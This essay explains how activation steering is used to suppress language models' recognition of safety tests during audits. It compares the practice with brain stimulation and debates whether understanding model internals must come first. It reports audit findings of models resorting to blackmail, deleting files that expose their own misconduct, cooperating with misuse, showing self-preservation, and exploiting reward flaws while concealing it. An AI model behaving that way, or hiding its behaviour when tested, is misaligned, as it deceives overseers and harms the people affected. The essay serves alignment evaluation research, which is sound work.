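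Anthropic found similar results in an early version of Mythos Preview, the restricted model it announced in April 2026. Cooperation with misuse increased the most. Average scores for deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10.

Later models have continued to recognise tests. In May 2026 Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of this in Claude Opus 4.8. In June it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models did, and that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic described the effects on behaviour as modest in both cases.

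### Models whose behaviour in real use is known

We can't check whether steering gave the right answer for Sonnet 4.5, because nobody knows how often it would misbehave if the same situations were real. Tim Hua and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by training a model to behave differently when tested. They trained it on documents that described it as adding type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in real use. The documents also described a cue that always meant a test. The researchers then rewarded the model for using type hints in test settings.

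Steering against recognition of tests made the model write code as it did in real use, even when the cue was present. The researchers computed the vector from the original model, before they taught it the new habit, so the vector could not directly reflect that training. This result is the best evidence that the method can work. But type hints have nothing to do with safety, and the researchers had taught the model an unusually clear rule. A disturbance alone could also make a newly trained habit disappear, so even this test needs control vectors.

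Other researchers have applied Hua and colleagues' approach to models whose behaviour in real use is unknown. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to check a test of self-preservation in Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model. Suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested left the score almost unchanged. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the score from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the share of answers containing words about being tested from 0.8% to 5.2%. Nemotron may hide self-preservation when it recognises a test, but there was apparently little recognition to suppress in this one. The vector could also have lowered the score in some other way.

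Heidari and colleagues found a similar limit in six open models. They computed a direction from Hua and colleagues' 16 prompt pairs. At its best layer in each model, the direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, and in most of the models a random direction did about as well. Few answers mentioned a test at all, and at least 93.9% showed no sign of test awareness.

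Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models. In three of them, steering towards test recognition made remarks about being tested more common, as expected, but steering away from it did not consistently make them rarer. The remarks were already so rare that the experiment could not show whether suppression worked. A vector that makes a model talk about tests may still fail to stop it from recognising one.

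### What steering has to get right

An audit is meant to estimate how a model would behave without recognising the test. Steering shows how the model behaves with a vector subtracted. The difference between the two matters:

Δ = rE + D

Δ is the measured change in misbehaviour, E is the change that would follow if the model completely stopped recognising the test, r is the share of recognition that steering removes, and D is the change in misbehaviour caused by the vector's other effects. The formula is a simplification, since behaviour may not change in proportion to recognition.

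Suppose misbehaviour rises by 8 percentage points. If steering removed all recognition and did nothing else, E is 8. If it removed half, E is 16. If it removed all of it but also caused 6 of the 8 points by disrupting the model, E is 2. A change of zero is just as ambiguous, since either recognition made no difference or steering did not remove it.

| Failure | Effect on the audit | How to detect it |
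|---|---|---|
| The model still recognises the test | Misbehaviour usually looks too rare | An independent readout, or a more realistic version of the test |
| The vector causes misbehaviour directly | Misbehaviour looks too common | Control vectors, and the same vector in situations that the model takes to be real |
| The model compensates during its answer | Misbehaviour usually looks too rare | Readings throughout the conversation |

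In practice, steering does not always fully remove a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, Anthropic used a tool that describes Opus 4.6's activations in words to look for recognition that the model did not mention. Steering nearly eliminated explicit remarks about testing. Unstated recognition also fell substantially but remained fairly common. The steered model almost never resorted to blackmail, but some recognition remained, so this is weak evidence about what it would do if it believed the situation was real.

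Direct damage is harder to rule out. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete files that would expose its own misconduct. With one vector suppressed, it deleted them without discussing the matter, whereas the unsteered model usually discussed it even when it misbehaved. Anthropic suggested that steering might have made the model take every obvious action without considering the ethics, or might have impaired its reasoning. In another case, the steered model wrote that using certain private data would break the rules, then used it anyway. It still knew the rules, but several explanations for its behavior remain possible.

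Cooperation with misuse is an especially suspect outcome because Korznikov and colleagues found that even random vectors can weaken refusals. Anthropic's neutral contrasts address part of this concern. Measuring how much the recognition vectors overlap with the refusal direction would also help, since that overlap predicted this kind of side effect in Li and colleagues' experiments.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in GPT-OSS-20b, adding features for sycophancy increased evaluation awareness about as much as adding features for scheming did. If sycophancy and evaluation awareness share directions in other models too, an audit that suppresses one by steering may also change the other.

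Anthropic offers a more benign explanation for Opus 4.6. Checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, both in audits and in real use. Suppressing that check would then remove a safeguard that normally benefits users, and the audit would make the model look worse than it is. The blogger thezvi says in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this should not be very hard to test. Researchers could see whether the model also checks for a test when someone really tries to misuse it.

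A model could compensate for the steering in two ways. A long scenario keeps supplying clues, so the model may recognise the test again later, much as McKenzie and colleagues' model returned to the subject while the steering continued. The model might also detect the steering itself, which Fonseca Rivera and Africa showed models can learn to do. If developers steered only during tests, steering would become another sign of a test.

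*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* tested steering with false facts because audits have a similar aim, which is to make a model believe a test is real. The failures with larger models are a warning for audits, but the experiment did not measure how well audits work. The paper suggests that steering against a clear, known fact might do more harm than steering against a vague inference about being tested.

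### Evidence from language autoencoders and more realistic tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, to look for unspoken recognition in Opus 4.6. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation as showing recognition if any description did. An AI model graded the descriptions and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186.

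The method flagged 2 of 50 real coding conversations, both about designing tests. In 10 of 16 sets of test conversations, it flagged more than 5%. In seven of those ten sets, the model never mentioned a test aloud. These figures support the idea that counting spoken remarks misses some cases where a model recognizes a test, although 5% is barely above the 4% flagged in the real conversations.

The researchers then steered the model towards and away from recognition on six tests. The share of flagged conversations rose and fell as expected on all six, including tests on which the model never mentioned being tested. This is useful evidence that the vectors affect recognition, but it is not fully independent. The researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the autoencoder read, so the descriptions may partly reflect the vectors.

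Changing the prompts avoids this problem. The researchers had Claude rewrite the user prompts in 11 tests to look more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The share of flagged conversations fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance. Because this result didn't involve steering, it is better evidence that the descriptions track whether the model recognizes a test. It also suggests a more direct way to audit a model, by making the test convincing and watching what the model does.

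The share of flagged conversations depends on how many tokens are checked, because a single hit among 50 tokens is enough to flag a conversation. It therefore does not measure how strongly the model represents being in a test. If a description wrongly suggested recognition once in 1,000 tokens, about 5% of conversations would be flagged by mistake. The method can also miss obvious cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer conversations than there were answers from Opus 4.6 that openly mentioned a test, because the remark was only a small part of a long answer.

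Different readouts don't always agree. Anthropic found signs of recognition in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns in audit conversations, where it was mostly unspoken, and in about 0.3% of its turns in real coding sessions. The results of a probe for the same thing agreed only weakly with the written descriptions. The gap between audits and coding sessions may partly reflect the subject matter, since most coding sessions involve nothing as dramatic as a shutdown or a crime.

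Anthropic also looked for a link between recognition and behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 without steering, using 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model. Among the answers that did not mention a test, activity in the four features that had grown during training predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This supports the steering result, but recognition evidently explained only a small part of why the model behaved well in some answers and badly in others.

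Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. AI agents investigating the model could identify this hidden motive with the help of an autoencoder, even without access to the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Autoencoders of the first kind trained on a later layer revealed some of the model's odd preferences but not the motive behind them. Finding no sign of such a motive at one layer is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't have one.

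### How much trust each use needs

Steering a chatbot towards a friendlier style requires the least trust. If the vector makes the answers too effusive, users notice, and the company can weaken it or switch it off. The company still needs to check for hidden side effects such as weaker refusals, but it can judge the style by reading the answers.

Using steering to search for possible misbehaviour requires somewhat more trust. The vector may produce false alarms, which waste time, but researchers can check each one. If a steered model deletes incriminating files, they can build a more realistic version of the scenario and see whether the unsteered model does the same. They can then judge whether the problem is real without knowing exactly what the vector did.

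More is at stake when a developer uses a vector as a safeguard in a product. Attackers will look for prompts on which it fails, and a failure may go unnoticed until someone has caused harm. By monitoring real conversations, the developer can find some of these failures and try to correct them.

Developers need the most trust in steering when they treat an unchanged score as evidence that a model is safe. An ineffective vector would also leave the score unchanged, so they have to show that the vector removed the model's recognition that it was being tested, throughout the test, without making the model behave better in some other way. Hua and colleagues came close to showing this for a harmless coding habit. For blackmail in Opus 4.6, Anthropic's own readout showed that a good deal of recognition remained.

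Release decisions depend on judgements of this kind. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

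## How far the comparison holds, and whether understanding must come first

Anthropic has used steering to help judge several models before release, although nobody knows exactly what the steering vectors change inside them. Doctors who implant electrodes in the brain also act on partial knowledge. How much AI developers can learn from those doctors depends on how closely a model resembles a patient.

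### Earlier comparisons with the brain

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that leaders of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks, have sometimes called it the "neuroscience of artificial neural networks". In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei likens turning up a feature to "zapping a precise part of someone's brain". The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* instead aims to copy the brain's strengths. People still recognise a chihuahua in a photo after someone adds faint noise that makes an AI system call it a microwave, so an AI that worked more like a brain might be harder to fool.

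Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, call steering "a form of artificial neuromodulation". They are comparing it to chemicals such as serotonin, not to electrodes. These chemicals adjust how the brain works in general, for example how cautious a person is, without carrying information about a particular task. The researchers looked in five language models for six comparable settings, including confidence, effort and awareness of being tested. For each setting they wrote 200 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt calls the model a mathematical expert and the second calls it a small model that often makes mistakes. They then trained probes to tell the two kinds of prompt apart and steered along the probes' directions.

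In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, steering towards quick answers shortened replies by 28%, while accuracy on school mathematics rose from 81% to 88%. The comparison with serotonin fits this result well, because the vector changed how the model worked without supplying any answers. It fits Golden Gate Claude badly, because that vector changed what the model talked about. Steering also didn't reliably control some of the six settings. Steering towards awareness of being tested made two of the models write more informally, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Probes could detect almost perfectly whether the larger Qwen models were writing for an expert or a child, but steering along that direction alone hardly changed the answers.

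The MIT Media Lab's *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* reverses the comparison by using a language model as a stand-in for a human brain. A second program reads and steers the model's activations, as a future implant might do with a person's brain activity. Steering suited to the task improved the model's performance, but misaligned steering reduced it by more. The researchers suggest that the risks of badly aimed stimulation may therefore far outweigh the benefits of well-aimed stimulation.

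That is a sensible warning for implant designers, but the result may have a simpler cause. Training has already adjusted the model to do such tasks well, so its performance can fall much further than it can rise. A depressed patient starts from a much worse position, so the balance of risk and benefit could be quite different.

### Where a model differs from a patient

These comparisons mostly concern how brains and networks work. The clinical record is useful for judging whether a promising early result will hold up, and several differences matter for that judgment.

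| | Patient | Model | Effect on trust in steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Surgeons can operate on only a few people | Researchers can copy the model and test it thousands of times | Raises it |
| Switching off | Effects can outlast the current | Each new run starts from the same weights | Raises it |
| Recording | Electrodes pick up a small part of the brain's activity | Researchers can record every activation | Raises it |
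| Placebo response | Hope can improve mood | The model has no hopes about treatment | Raises it slightly |
| Change over time | Human brains stay much the same for generations | Developers replace models within months | Lowers it |
| Conditions of use | Doctors can choose patients like those in the trial | Users send requests that nobody tested | Lowers it |
| Recognition | Patients may guess that the device is on | A model may recognise the test or the steering | Lowers it |
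| Unexpected effects | Patients often report them | The model usually gives no warning | Lowers it |

The biggest advantage of activation steering over brain stimulation is that tests are easy to repeat. The subcallosal depression trial needed 90 operations, and its confidence interval still extended about 17 percentage points either way. If about 20% of a model's answers show some behaviour, a test with 5,000 prompts in each condition gives an interval of about 1.6 points either way.

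Resetting the model also avoids a problem in the Dutch depression trial. When those patients got worse on sham stimulation, some of the decline may have been a reaction to losing the current. A model carries nothing over from one run to the next unless someone includes the earlier text in the prompt, so researchers can compare steering on and off as often as they like, in any order.

A steering test still needs a control group, even though models have no placebo response. Luo and colleagues got about a quarter of their vector's effect on sycophancy from random directions. The people who judge the answers can also be biased by the results they hope to see.

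Steering evidence can be out of date within a year, while medical evidence stays useful for longer. The FDA approved thalamic stimulation for epilepsy eight years after the main trial appeared, and the trial was still informative because patients' brains worked the same way. Anthropic, in contrast, had to compute new steering vectors for each of the four models it audited between September 2025 and April 2026, and the effects varied from model to model. Researchers can repeat the tests for every release, but they never build up ten years of experience with one model as neurologists do with one brain region.

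Patients also report effects without being asked, as the first six in Toronto did when they described sudden calm or a brighter room. A chatbot does not report that a vector meant to change its writing style has also weakened its refusals, so its developer may not find out until a user sends a harmful request.

### The case for steering first

Doctors have often used treatments before anyone could explain how they work, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and aspirin. People had taken aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained how it works in 1971, and they would have gained nothing by waiting for his explanation. The explanation also didn't reveal every danger. Around 1980, researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children, by comparing children who had taken the drug with others who had not.

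Zou and colleagues make a related argument for representation engineering, which they called a top-down approach, an idea borrowed from cognitive neuroscience. Psychologists can learn a good deal about memory without mapping every connection between neurons. Zou and colleagues argue that researchers can likewise study and control a property such as honesty through the overall pattern of a model's activations, without first tracing how each part of the network works.

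Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) applies this attitude to safety research. The company's interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but was disappointed by its progress. It now chooses a practical goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests, and a "proxy task" it can measure today, such as removing that difference in a current model. The team tries simple methods like prompting and steering first, and develops new ones only when those fail.

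Its leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The auditors understood very little of what was happening inside the model, but steering exposed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. The team concludes that "partial understanding sufficed". It was enough to show that the perfect score was misleading, but not to measure the misbehaviour. The team's figure of roughly 8% comes from the vectors with the largest effects, and the team acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such behaviour comes from suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested or from side effects of the vector.

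Hewitt gives similar advice for a more sceptical reason. If one direction can steer a model towards four unrelated tasks, researchers should expect a network to respond in complicated ways to any intervention. Hewitt therefore urges them to focus on strong evaluations and whatever best controls and monitors models, even if that means giving up an attractive theory.

Waiting for a full explanation could also take too long. Google DeepMind's team is uncertain when AI will match people at most intellectual work, but it thinks two to five years is likely enough to justify favouring research that would produce useful results within that time. Full understanding may never come. In his introduction to a September 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, a member of the team, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

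The main weakness of this approach is that researchers can get better at the proxy task without getting closer to the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly plans to lie. The detector would do very well on a test full of such plans but miss a more careful liar. *balancing rigor and utility*, a review that broadly supports the approach, considers this its main risk. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* goes further and argues that a field which rewards measurable results will stop trying to understand models. That seems too pessimistic, because a proxy task can itself test understanding. Google DeepMind recommends one in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others, who don't know the goal, try to find it.

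### The case for understanding first

Amodei argues that developers can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour, or confidently rule it out, without knowing what produces it. Jailbreaks, for example, can trick a model in a huge number of ways, and at present the only way to discover a particular one is to try it. If researchers could see how a model stores dangerous knowledge and what determines whether it reveals that knowledge, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

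Deception is even harder to detect with behavioural tests. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is unreliable. Asking more such questions would not help much if the model can predict which answer the tester wants. A few months after the essay appeared, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this concern more concrete by recognising tests, though a model that does so is not necessarily trying to deceive anyone.

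Amodei also wants interpretability to serve as an independent check. Developers train models to behave well, so a model that does well in a test may only have learned to look good. Readings of the model's internal state are more informative, as long as developers haven't trained the model to produce reassuring ones. Amodei therefore recommends treating these readings like a hidden exam and using them sparingly during training.

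In the essay, Amodei worries about deploying extremely powerful systems that nobody understands. He does not ask developers to stop steering, and he uses Golden Gate Claude as an example of progress. In 2025 he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought extremely powerful systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, understanding could easily come too late. He proposed speeding up interpretability research and using export controls on chips to gain time.

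Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved closer to Google DeepMind's position. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work. The team now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of misbehaviour and detecting it as it happens.

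Lindsey's reasons still support looking inside models. Researchers can learn a lot from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but newer models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, tests that rely on a model's text will miss more. The update therefore supports the claim that behavioural tests are not enough, but not the claim that a complete explanation must come first.

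The company Goodfire takes a middle position in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. It describes current training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, change something and hope the tests catch every problem. Goodfire wants to see what a model is learning from each example and keep only the useful part. A model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang, for instance, should learn the mathematics but not the slang. The company believes researchers can already detect and shape broad traits, such as caution, without a complete account of the model.

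Goodfire's plan conflicts with Amodei's advice to keep interpretability separate from training. The company suggests using one set of interpretability methods to train a model and another to test it. It also reports training a model with rewards based on a probe that detects false statements. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, and it could still detect false statements in the trained model afterwards. This is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a probe that still works for factual errors might not work for deception.

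A fuller understanding may also be closer than Nanda thought in 2025. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an audit of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Cammarata's essay on neurons. About 90% of the neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2 to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If other models are similar, researchers could start from parts that already make sense. They would still have to explain how more than a million neurons work together, which is probably the harder task.

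### How well tests predict new conditions

Both sides want to test models and now accept that some knowledge of their internals is useful. They disagree mainly about how much a good result in tested conditions reveals about untested ones.

Suppose a steered model receives 3,000 test requests and never misbehaves. If real requests are like the test, the true failure rate is probably below 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Now suppose that 1% of real requests are of a kind that the test left out. The overall failure rate is

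F = 0.99a + 0.01b

where a is the failure rate on the kinds of request in the test and b is the rate on the others. The test limits a to about 0.1%. It puts no limit on b, so F could be as high as 1.1%. With a million test requests of the same kinds, F could still be 1%.

People who favor steering models before understanding them expect b to be close to a, or expect wider testing to find most of the kinds of request that are missing. Those who want understanding first doubt that developers can anticipate every kind of request, and want to use knowledge of the mechanism to limit b.

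The evidence on steering itself is mixed. Tan and colleagues' good vectors usually still worked under new instructions, but less well. Li, Bai and colleagues report a more optimistic result for probes, which they trained on mathematics and exam questions and then used unchanged on short factual questions. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the probes averaged 81% in the Qwen models but only 54% in Llama 4. But the new prompts used the same framing sentences as the old ones. A probe could have succeeded by responding to that wording, so even the Qwen result is weak evidence about truly unfamiliar conditions.

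Unlearning is a clearer case in which tests misled developers. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they examined seemed to hide dangerous knowledge, even though models appeared to have lost it when given an ordinary exam. Training can create a similar problem. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the advice task looked quite different from the test. The failures here involve training rather than steering, but in each case a good score on familiar questions did not reliably predict what the model would do elsewhere.

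Understanding the mechanism might not have helped researchers predict better. Google DeepMind's team expected classifiers built from interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. Hase and colleagues could locate a fact in a model but did not learn from this where best to edit it. Brain stimulation has similar cases. In the BRIGhTMIND trial, for example, choosing a target from each patient's brain connections gave no better results than using the standard site. In all three cases, researchers knew something about the system's internals but not how the whole system would respond.

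More detailed knowledge has sometimes helped. Anthropic studied several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. The features looked alike in the text that activated them and the words they promoted, but only one was connected to later features for acting on desperation. The others led to features for discussing it. Turning up that one feature made the model resort to blackmail, while turning up the others had no effect. People who think understanding must come first hope for predictions like this, but it is a single example, and the researchers still had to run the test to confirm it.

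A fair comparison would have some researchers predict a vector's effect on new prompts from its earlier test results, and others predict it from the model's internals. Anthropic's experiment with ten groups of similar features tested only predictions from the internals. Claude did not have the results of steering the same features on other prompts, and a few quick tests of that kind might have helped it as much as knowing the features' connections did.
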